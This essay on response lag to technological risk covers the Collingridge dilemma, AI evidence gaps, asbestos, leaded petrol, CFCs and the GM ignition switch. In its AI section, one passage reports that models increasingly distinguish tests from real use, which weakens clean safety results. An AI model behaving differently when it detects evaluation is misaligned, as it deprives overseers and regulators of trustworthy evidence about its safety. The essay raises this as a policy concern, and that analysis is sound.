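# Slow Responses to Technological Risk, and Response Lag as a Risk in Itself

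## What response lag means and why it is hard to avoid

In the early 1950s, the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit traced the smog over Los Angeles largely to car exhaust. Most new American cars did not carry a catalytic converter, the device that cleans exhaust, until the 1975 model year. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2017) that regulation often follows this order even for well-understood risks, with millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone starts cleaning them up.

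Response lag is the time between a credible sign of a hazard and a response that reduces the harm. It has three parts. Detection lag lasts until the people who could act learn of the hazard. During this time, a credible sign may sit in a laboratory notebook or a company's complaints file. Decision lag runs from a verified sign to a binding decision to act, and implementation lag runs from that decision to its effect on the hazard. In the smog case, the US Congress made its main decision in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Carmakers then needed about five years to fit catalytic converters, and older cars kept polluting until their owners scrapped them.

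The remedy depends on which part of the lag is long. More research into the cause of smog would have helped little in 1965, because chemists already knew the cause. Faster action by Congress could not have replaced the cars already on the road.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A figure for response lag means little unless the reader knows which two events it was measured between. Eighteen years passed between Haagen-Smit's 1952 paper on smog and the 1970 Clean Air Act. Thirty-two years passed between the summer of 1943, when a choking haze first alarmed Los Angeles, and the arrival of the 1975 cars with catalytic converters. Both figures are accurate, so a writer can choose the one that better supports their argument.

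Measuring from the first warning gives the longest lag and is the easiest choice to abuse. People who study a disaster work backwards and find the early warning that turned out to be right, but it was one of many at the time, and a good number of the others may have been wrong. The first solid study is a fairer starting point, though someone has to judge what counts as solid, usually with hindsight. Measuring from expert consensus gives the shortest lag, but the result is perverse when an industry disputes the science, because each year of successful dispute postpones the start by a year and the measured lag does not grow. For hazards with histories as long as those of asbestos or leaded petrol, the choice of starting point can change the measured lag by decades.

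Occasionally an official's statement helps date the start of a response lag. In July 2026, at the launch of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the work of forty scientists, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). His remark marks the latest defensible start for the risks the panel describes, but the lag can be dated from earlier. Governments had singled out safety risks at the frontier of AI at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where they also commissioned the series of assessments that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) continues. By December 2026, the lag was five months if counted from Guterres's remark and three years if counted from the summit.

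The end of the interval is just as unclear, because an announcement, a law, its enforcement and a measurable fall in harm can be years apart. The European Union's AI Act has several key dates, none of which marks a fall in harm. The Act was adopted in 2024. Most of it applied from August 2026, but the main obligations on high-risk systems start in December 2027 for one group and in August 2028 for another, according to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), an article on robots that run on general AI models.

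Liu proposes measuring lag up to a substantive response, meaning one that changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The test is rather lenient about reviews, since a regulator can open one and close it years later without changing anything. It works for measuring how long decisions take, but response lag as a whole has to be measured until the harm decreases. Liu also cautions that a regulator may respond quickly to everything it sees and still be far behind if it receives reports from only a small share of the places where people use the technology.

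### The Collingridge dilemma

Some of the delay comes from how technologies develop. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). In a technology's early stages, people can still control it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

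A technology's effects are hard to foresee early because many appear only when it spreads and people arrange their lives around it. A few hundred cars, for example, do not produce smog. Controlling the technology later is hard because of what Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing several. Parson adds that firms and users acquire an interest in keeping things as they are.

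The dilemma can be challenged. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt doubt its three underlying assumptions, which concern time, knowledge and power. They object, for example, that it puts control in the hands of outsiders such as politicians and leaves out the researchers who shape a technology from within. They also note that Collingridge is vague about what "early" and "late" mean, which matters a good deal for measuring lag. If there is a middle period when the evidence is already decent and change is still easy, a society can avoid the dilemma by acting then, and the practical task is to recognise that period when it comes.

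Collingridge still thought control was possible, though Genus and Stirling complain that people constantly cite his dilemma and seldom read on to his remedies. He accepted that knowledge would come late and wanted to make late action easier by having decision-makers prefer technologies whose errors they could correct. That meant keeping several technical options open, limiting entrenchment, choosing systems that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and favouring many small units over a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

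Parson tests the argument against the historical record and finds the tension real but not disabling. Industrial democracies have controlled many risks well over the past forty years, most often where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. A new kind of factory, for example, still emits known pollutants that regulators know how to limit. Nuclear power and civil aviation were also controlled well, in their case because a limited number of competent operators could build in layers of redundancy from the start. The difficult cases involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend heavily on how people behave, and capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI closely fits the last description, so the past successes are a weak guide to how well its risks will be controlled.

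Advocates of control tend to lose the first round or two and win later, as the harm grows and the remedies get cheaper. Parson counts the later win as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change comes before the controls do. Much of the disagreement over whether lag matters is about how often that condition holds.

Better knowledge alone would not remove the delay. Parson also describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish can be caught without depleting the stock. Political pressure leads officials to favor optimistic estimates, and boats take too many fish despite laws meant to prevent it.

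### The pacing problem

In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology was accelerating while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures were often gridlocked. Rulemaking had "ossified", meaning that it had slowed as agencies added more and more analysis to satisfy statutes and survive court challenges. Court cases were also slow. In 2001, a US appeals court judging Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier remarked that six years seemed like an eternity in the computer industry. Marchant wrote that this pacing problem leaves some hazards under obsolete rules and others without any meaningful rules.

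The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma are easily confused, but solving one would not solve the other. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still not know what to put in it while a technology was young, and a parliament with perfect foresight would still need time to legislate. Of the three lags, the pacing problem lies mostly in decision, whereas Collingridge's argument concerns detection early in a technology's life and decision and implementation later on.

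How serious the mismatch is depends on how technological speed is measured. Counts of patents or transistors are commonly used as evidence of acceleration, but they do not measure hazards. What AI systems can do is a more relevant measure. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace holds, a bill that takes two years to pass will come into force when the systems can handle tasks roughly ten to sixty times as long as those its drafters had in mind. Longer tasks do not translate neatly into greater danger, but a rule based on what the systems could do at the start would probably miss a lot.

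### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face what they call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. Acting early risks "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They attribute the dilemma to gaps in scientific understanding and to developers having information that outsiders lack.

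Those privately held facts make AI different from the case Collingridge described, in which nobody knows enough in the early years. AI developers may know a good deal, because they see the training data, the internal test results and the problems that came up during development. The United Nations panel observes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Detection lag can therefore last longer for a regulator than for the company.

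Testing has also become less reliable. Both groups of scientists report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

The panel states the dilemma more bluntly, saying that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but by the time it exists "it might be too late". The panel mentions only the danger of acting too late, while Bengio and colleagues also mention the danger of acting too soon. The panel is mandated to inform governments without prescribing policy. Guterres, who had no such restriction, warned in a United Nations press release (2026) that "the cost of waiting is rising".

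The panel nonetheless judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to tests that developers and evaluators keep updating, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and monitoring and incident reports after release. These would help detect risks sooner, but they would do little to help a government that has the evidence and cannot agree on how to respond.

### Acting too late and acting on a false alarm

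A policymaker who receives a warning can err by acting too late on a real hazard or by acting on a false alarm, a warning about a hazard that turns out to be absent or minor. Given the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error tends to increase the risk of the other, because both depend on how much proof the policymaker requires before acting.

Suppose a government receives 100 warnings, 20 of which concern real hazards (the figures here are invented). If it acts on the first solid study, it responds in time to 16 of the real hazards but also acts on 24 of the 80 false alarms. If it waits for expert consensus, it acts on only 4 false alarms but responds in time to only 6 real hazards. Waiting therefore prevents 20 responses to false alarms but makes 10 more responses to real hazards late. Waiting is better only if a late response does less harm than acting on two false alarms, and whether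 it does will differ between a food dye and a pathogen.

False alarms and early rules that fit badly can also do harm. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists later learned that a great many chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that nearly all food contains traces of possible carcinogens. Courts required agencies to apply the law literally, and Congress did not relax it for pesticide residues until 1996. Institutions that are slow to make rules are also slow to withdraw bad ones, which is probably the best practical argument for hesitating.

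AI law may already have the same problem. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which may make the training threshold a less reliable guide to risk.

The trade-off holds for a given body of evidence and kind of response, and either can change. Faster monitoring lets a government separate real hazards from false ones sooner, which reduces both errors. If a response is cheap and easy to undo, a false alarm does less harm, so a government can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Collingridge's preference for correctable choices therefore applies to the rules as well as to the technology.

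### Slowness as a fact and slowness as a risk

None of this shows that response lag calls for more than patience. In his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Andrew Askland considers whether the gap between law and technology is inevitable and people should learn to accommodate it. He rejects the idea because judges, legislators and regulators cannot apply sound principles to facts they do not understand. His argument concerns the health of institutions, though, and does not show that any particular delay hurt anyone.

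Response lag is a risk in itself only if the delay adds harm that a feasible earlier response would have prevented, so showing that a response was slow is not enough. A ten-year lag may do less harm than an earlier rule would have if the hazard reaches few people and its damage is reversible. A lag of months can do a lot of harm when exposure, the number of people or systems the hazard can reach, is growing fast. The web took about fifteen years to reach a billion users; ChatGPT, by the United Nations panel's figures, reached a hundred million in two months. If exposure doubles every year and harm rises in proportion, the fourth year of delay does more damage than the first three combined (eight units against one, two and four).

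Liu treats lag as a "risk multiplier", something that enlarges other harms and does not replace them. This avoids double counting. Exhaust fumes did the harm in Los Angeles, so listing the delay as a second risk would count the same damaged lungs twice. The harm to attribute to lag is the harm that occurred minus the harm that would have occurred under the fastest response open to the authorities at the time, including the drawbacks of that response. Estimating it requires a judgement about what the authorities could reasonably have known and done, and hindsight can distort that judgement as it distorts the choice of a starting date.

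## Asbestos, leaded petrol and ozone-depleting gases: how long public authorities took

Britain banned asbestos a hundred years after a factory inspector warned about it. The United States took seventy-three years to get lead out of petrol after a chemist warned against it. Governments agreed to limit ozone-depleting gases thirteen years after two chemists described the danger. The European Environment Agency collected histories like these in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) and in a second volume of the same name (2013).

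Each of these histories divides into detection, decision and implementation lag. Officials often heard a warning years before anyone confirmed it, and those years count here as detection lag because nobody yet had a verified sign to act on.

### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and heat. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, Gee and Greenberg date the first British warning to 1898. That year Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly harming workers. A government medical inspector had seen sharp, jagged particles in the dust under a microscope. Deane's findings appeared in the Chief Inspector's annual report, but nobody refuted them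 or acted on them.

In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with diseased lungs. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and no one checked whether the nine colleagues had died. Also in 1906, a French factory inspector reported about fifty deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. Britain's factory department investigated in 1912 and 1917 and both times found too little evidence to do more. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada had found enough evidence to refuse cover to asbestos workers.

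Detection lag ended in 1930, when the medical inspector E. R. A. Merewether and the factory inspector C. W. Price published the first health survey of asbestos workers. Of the 363 people they studied, a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66% among those with twenty or more years in the job and zero among those with less than four. The survey covered only current employees and missed those who had already left because of illness, so the true rates were probably higher.

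The government then took only a year to decide. Its 1931 regulations were the first in the world to control asbestos dust, and they meet Liu's test of a substantive response because they changed an enforceable duty. Inspectors barely enforced them, bringing two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they did not protect insulation workers and others who used the products and often breathed more dust.

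A second response lag began in 1935, when doctors started reporting lung cancers in asbestos workers. Germany made the disease grounds for compensation in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that workers at the Turner Brothers factory in Rochdale with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. The company had asked for the study, but its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been exposed to asbestos, some as children playing on waste dumps. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

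Britain updated its asbestos dust limits in 1969 without taking cancer into account. It tightened them again in the 1980s, after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma after working in an asbestos plant for a few months. The government adopted a full ban in 1998, forty-three years after Doll's paper, and the ban took effect in 1999.

People continued to die after asbestos imports ended, because mesothelioma appears on average about forty years after first exposure. Around 2000, Gee and Greenberg expected past exposure to cause 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following decades. Most of those deaths would result from the use of asbestos itself rather than from delay in banning it. For the effect of delay, they cite a study for Greenpeace, which estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965, when experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence,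 would have spared about 34,000 people compared with the actual ban in 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims in total between 1969 and 2030. The study assumes that the Netherlands could have managed without asbestos in 1965. That may be optimistic, since Gee and Greenberg say only that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s, though some were in use much earlier.

The United States has been even slower. Its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1991. In March 2024 the agency issued a narrower rule against the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, such as gaskets, some brake parts and the diaphragms used in making chlorine. The phase-out periods range from months to years. In 2025 the agency considered rewriting the rule, which could have taken two and a half years, but it dropped the plan in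 July, as Bloomberg Law reported in *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025).

On 19 November 2026 the court that had struck down the 1989 ban dismissed every challenge to the new one. Chemical companies' associations had argued that the rule went too far, and a union, firefighters and health groups that it did not go far enough. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Engelhardt (2026) held for the court that none of them had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. The ban survives, but the court did not rule on whether it is lawful, and Engelhardt noted that other judges of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule on its merits. According to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, a lawyer's commentary on the ruling (Gelman, 2026), asbestos already in place remains unregulated.

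### Leaded petrol and Kehoe's rule

In 1921 researchers at General Motors under Thomas Midgley discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped "knock", the premature ignition of fuel in an engine. In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale in early 1923, chemistry professor Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger at street level on busy roads. According to Needleman and Gee's chapter in the 2013 volume, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the head of the service, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, then asked General Motors whether it had considered the effect on public health. Midgley replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration" and, though it had no experimental data, was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

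In the autumn of 1924, five workers died within about a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded petrol. At least one of them had hallucinations and violent fits of paranoia before dying. At least six more workers died at two other plants that handled the compound. New York State banned leaded petrol, the makers suspended sales, and the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington for May 1925.

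The conference lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor whom General Motors had hired the year before, answered for the industry. He promised that if anyone showed that leaded petrol posed "an actual hazard" to the public, the companies would stop selling it "from that moment". Until then, he argued, nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinion".

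The historian Alan Loeb later named this the Kehoe rule. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, draws on Loeb's work to explain why the companies could not lose under the rule. They were right to keep selling leaded petrol if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, they could sell it for the many years that proof would take, while the public carried the risk. Kehoe never said how much evidence would count as showing a hazard, and no law bound the companies to the promise, so critics could not establish that the companies had broken it.

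Still, it was reasonable of Kehoe to ask for facts. As Nriagu acknowledges, the health experts at the conference had little scientific evidence of danger to the public. One of them, a New York doctor named Touart, wanted leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous, a test hardly any new product could pass. Kehoe's rule did its damage because the people who had to find the facts lacked the money and access to do so.

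After the conference, a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service instead took Kehoe's advice and left further research to the industry. For the next forty years, according to Needleman and Gee, the companies that made and sold the additive ran and paid for all the studies of it. Kehoe directed the main laboratory, which the companies also funded.

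The basic flaw in his research was that his comparison groups were also exposed to lead. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that it occurred naturally in the body and did little harm. When critics objected that the second group had been breathing the same air, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. He found lead in their bodies, food and utensils, and took this as confirmation.

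In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist known for measuring the age of the Earth, showed that a level of lead could be typical of the whole population without being natural or safe. Using ice cores from Greenland and very old human remains, Patterson and his colleagues found that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. This meant that Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated as well. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publication so that other scientists could refute it. Patterson turned down research money from Ethyl, the company that made the additive, and afterwards lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

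If detection ended with Patterson's paper, it took forty-three years, and the decision took another eight. The Senate held hearings in 1966, Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and in December 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol gradually. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, then lost on appeal in 1976. The appeal judges held that under the Clean Air Act regulators should act before the harm occurs. The EPA had issued its order without full proof. If verification dates from Herbert Needleman's 1979 study, which linked the lead in children's milk teeth to lower intelligence scores, the order came six years before verification.

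The catalytic converter contributed at least as much to the decision as medical evidence did, because lead ruins the platinum inside it. General Motors had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that lead would have to be removed from petrol. In the 1980s, Germany wanted converters because air pollution was damaging its forests, so it backed a British proposal for unleaded petrol that had grown out of a public health campaign. Nigel Haigh, a specialist in environmental policy who contributed a panel to the chapter, calls it pure chance that the two concerns arose at the same time.

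The United States finished phasing out leaded petrol in 1995. Most other countries had done so by 2012, and Algeria, the last to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. The health benefits came long before the phase-out ended. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37%.

Needleman and Gee quote an estimate that lower blood lead raised average intelligence scores in the United States by five or six points, worth $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born each year. Removing lead from petrol does not account for the whole gain, because manufacturers also stopped using lead in food cans and household paint over the same period. The figure measures the benefit of acting, so estimating the cost of delay requires an assumption about how many years earlier the country could have acted. At the lower value,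 a ten-year delay near the peak of lead use would have cost about a trillion dollars. Hans von Storch and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of delay by modelling what would have happened if Germany had regulated leaded petrol in 1961 instead of 1972. They found that blood lead would have been lower throughout, but did not convert the difference into illness or money.

### Ozone-depleting gases

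Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they were stable and did not poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that, because CFCs were so stable, they could drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. This was still a hypothesis, and no one had yet measured any loss of ozone from CFCs.

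The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, and the European Community agreed on voluntary production limits the next year, according to *Ozone and CFC's*, a chronology in university course notes. The United Nations began drafting a treaty in 1981. In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. That spring Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every southern spring. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs by about half before the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a full phase-out.

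Detection therefore took eleven years and the international decision took two. The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), an environmental organisation in Washington, calls this an "immediate global response" in the subtitle of *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*. But shortly after the treaty, Farman attributed the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement" in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*. Farman's view seems closer to the truth. American regulators acted on a hypothesis within four years, but CFCs continued to be used for cooling and foams, and no model had predicted the hole that his team found.

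CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the implementation lag is long however quickly factories stop making them. Developed countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. In the late 1990s the European Environment Agency thought a full recovery of the ozone layer unlikely before 2050, and a 2022 assessment for the United Nations put recovery over Antarctica at about 2066.

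The harm done by the thirteen-year wait is hard to find in the usual accounting. For example, IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) includes a table of the treaty's global benefits and costs from 1987 to 2060. Because the table starts with the treaty, it leaves out what an earlier treaty might have added.

### Why asbestos and lead took longer

The delay fell in a different place each time, as the dates show.

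| Hazard | Detection lag | Decision lag | Implementation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis, Britain | 32 years (1898–1930) | 1 year (1930–1931) | 38 years of weak enforcement before new rules (1931–1969) |
| Lung cancer from asbestos, Britain | 20 years (1935–1955) | 43 years (1955–1998) | 1 year to the ban, decades until deaths fall |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 43 years (1922–1965) | 8 years (1965–1973) | 22 years to the end of sales (1973–1995) |
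| CFCs, worldwide | 11 years (1974–1985) | 2 years (1985–1987) | 9 years to end most production in developed countries, about 80 for the ozone layer |

Asbestos is the clearest example of a hazard that is hard to prove because the harm appears decades after exposure. A study of workers who fell ill in 1955 measured the effect of dust they had breathed in the 1920s and 1930s. Factories had become cleaner since then, so managers could say the finding no longer applied. Testing that claim meant waiting another twenty to forty years, by which time factories would be cleaner again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". Murray reasoned this way in 1906, and a follow-up of the Rochdale workers Doll had studied, presented in 1964, suggested that the danger might have gone completely.

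Healthy survivors also made asbestos work look safer than it was. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party. This overlooked the people who had died from the dust. Deane had explained the same error in 1898 and asked for mortality statistics.

Long delays of this kind make a burden of proof like Kehoe's much harder to meet, and industry control over research makes it harder still. In the early 1960s the American doctor Irving Selikoff asked an asbestos company for its employment records, and the company refused. He used trade union records instead and found asbestosis in 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least twenty years' exposure. Critics of lead had no comparable source of independent data for forty years. With CFCs, by contrast, the warning came from university chemists and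 the decisive measurements came from a publicly funded survey. The survey's scientists measured ozone directly, so they did not have to wait for people to develop skin cancer.

Companies that had already invested in these products had a reason to prolong doubt about their dangers. Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, ten years after Doll's study, while sick workers, their families and the health service bore most of the cost of the disease. Needleman recalls asking a DuPont representative over dinner why the company had not developed a safer additive. The representative said DuPont's economists expected petrol sales to level off, so it would not spend $100 million on research. This is one person's memory of a conversation after a good deal of wine, but it fits how the companies behaved. Governments also had interests to protect. Britain cut the lead in petrol more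 slowly than Germany in the 1970s, and Haigh thinks this may have been because Europe's largest lead-additive plant was in Britain.

Substitutes, the usual explanation for the speed of the ozone agreement, only partly explain it, because asbestos and lead had substitutes too. Spray cans could use other gases or a simple pump, which kept down the cost of the 1978 ban, and chemical companies had promising replacements for refrigeration by the mid-1980s. But American oil refineries were already using mineral wool for insulation in the 1940s. In October 1921, Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on petrol blended with 30% alcohol and praised it as a clean fuel that did not knock, though he estimated that it was expensive at the time. Four years later, having invested in lead, he and his superior at General Motors denied that any alternative existed.

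The cases differed in who stood to gain from the change. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to make and sell the replacements, and a treaty that applied to all their competitors would create the market. If alcohol had replaced lead in petrol, farmers and distillers would have supplied it, leaving Ethyl with little to sell. Asbestos companies formed cartels that worked to hold back substitutes. General Motors' change of position also suggests that these incentives mattered, because the company turned against leaded petrol once it no longer owned Ethyl and needed catalytic converters to work. A government that wants a faster response might therefore benefit from asking whether the firms causing the harm can also profit from ending it.

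### How far the case studies can be trusted

The European Environment Agency commissioned fourteen case studies of well-known hazards for the 2001 volume. It asked the authors when the first credible warning came, what authorities and others did about it, what this cost or saved, and what others could learn. It drew twelve lessons from their answers. Among other things, it advised governments to monitor health and the environment over the long term, to assess a product's alternatives along with the product itself, to use the knowledge of workers and other lay people, and to keep regulators independent. The last lesson is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting on reasonable grounds for concern. The agency accepted that too much precaution can mean lost innovation, and it treated the amount of proof required as a political choice that should depend on the stakes.

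The 2013 volume added outside peer review and a list of seven questions. The agency concluded from the volume's nine historical cases of late action on health hazards, including leaded petrol, that the evidence had justified much earlier action, that businesses had been slow and sometimes obstructive, and that independent research had been valuable.

These cases don't show how common late responses are. The agency picked hazards that had already turned out to be serious and that authorities had once considered harmless, which made a late response almost a requirement for inclusion. Fourteen late responses would be 70% of the total if the last century produced twenty comparable hazards, but only 2% if it produced seven hundred. In 2001 the agency looked for cases of needless precaution and found none it considered suitable. The 2013 volume included a separate study of false alarms to try to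 fill that gap.

The choice of authors also calls for some caution. Farman wrote the chapter on ozone, and Greenberg had helped set up Britain's first register of mesothelioma cases. Needleman's chapter on lead describes the industry's attacks on him. The agency acknowledged in 2001 that its authors had taken part in the events. Participants know things that outsiders do not, but they are also unlikely to be generous to their old opponents. In choosing cases for the second volume, the agency took advice from members of the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of health scientists that Selikoff helped to found. The academy later joined the court challenge to the American asbestos rule, arguing that the rule was too weak.

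Hindsight is harder to correct for. The agency told its authors to judge decisions by "the spirit of the times", but Gee and Greenberg do not report how the factory inspectors' other warnings of the period turned out. In 1906 an official had one patient's story, a doctor's assurance that conditions had improved, and a French report that few people seem to have read. A ban would have been difficult to defend on that evidence, since asbestos was also preventing fires.

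The criticism that authorities failed to investigate does not rely on hindsight, because people asked for inquiries at the time, and these would have cost little compared with a ban. Deane asked for mortality figures in 1898, and an official in 1906 could still have checked whether nine people from one workroom had died. The 1926 committee on leaded petrol asked for continued research in the same report that cleared the product for sale. When the British government finally surveyed asbestos workers, it had its answer within about two years.

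## Companies that knew of a defect: the GM ignition switch and the Boeing 737 MAX

Delay can also arise within a single organisation after its staff have seen the defect. Engineers at General Motors (GM) reported in 2004 that one of its cars could switch itself off while moving, but the company did not recall it until 2014. Within five weeks of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, staff at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated how many more crashes to expect, but the agency let the airliner keep flying until after the second.

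### The GM ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled, the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, and the airbags stopped working.

Most of what outsiders know about GM's handling of the ignition switch defect comes from the *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), based on an inquiry led by a former federal prosecutor. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed over 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

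The first sign of the defect came in January 2002, before the cars went on sale, when the supplier, Delphi, tested samples of the switch and every set fell below GM's specification. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge of the part, chose to leave it alone rather than change it and delay production, in an email he signed "tired of the switch from hell". According to Fortune (2014), he told nobody that the switch was substandard.

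MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) describes how a Cobalt stalled on a GM test track in 2004 when the driver's knee brushed the key fob. That November, GM opened a formal problem report on the stalling and classed it as a customer satisfaction issue. This made a fix much less urgent, because US law requires a carmaker to recall cars with a safety defect, whereas fixes for customer satisfaction problems have to compete with other improvements for money.

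GM staff used the label because they generally thought that a driver whose engine stalled could still steer to the side of the road, according to a passage from Valukas quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a campaign group. The group pointed out that GM had lost a federal case on much the same question in 1976, when a judge found that a part whose failure stopped the car was an obvious safety hazard. The engineers who considered the stall harmless also had not connected it with the airbags.

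At the end of February 2005, GM sent a notice about the stalling to dealers but not to customers. It suggested that customers take nonessential items off their key chains. In March, engineers took possible solutions to two committees that reviewed changes to cars already in production. One committee drew its members from across the vehicle's systems so that someone would notice when a fault in one part affected another, but everyone missed that connection in this case. The engineers listed two "best solutions" in their presentation, neither of which improved the switch. GM eventually chose an interim remedy, a key with a small hole instead of a long slot, so that the key ring would pull on it less.

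Valukas wrote that the problem passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions, as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. One cause of this was what GM employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. According to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, nobody took responsibility for the switch and the problem never reached the company's top executives.

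DeGiorgio eventually fixed the switch. After bad press and customer complaints, he asked Delphi for a stronger spring and plunger, and he approved the new version in April 2006. But the new switch kept the old part number, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*. New cars became safer while older ones stayed on the road with the old switch, and anyone comparing the two would have assumed the switches were the same. DeGiorgio had copied other engineers in on the change, according to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014), but none of them seems to have told the people investigating the crashes.

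Outsiders found the discrepancy during a lawsuit against GM by testing switches from scrapped cars. Later switches took noticeably more force to turn, and GM's representatives had no record of a change, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014). GM engineer Brian Stouffer then found the papers DeGiorgio had signed. The company's own investigation ran for two and a half years and ended in late 2013. Insurance Journal reports that at one point a safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park.

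In February 2014, twelve years after the failed tests and a little over nine after the problem report, GM recalled about 800,000 cars. It soon raised the number to 2.6 million. GM linked the switch to more than fifty crashes and at least 13 deaths. GM's compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

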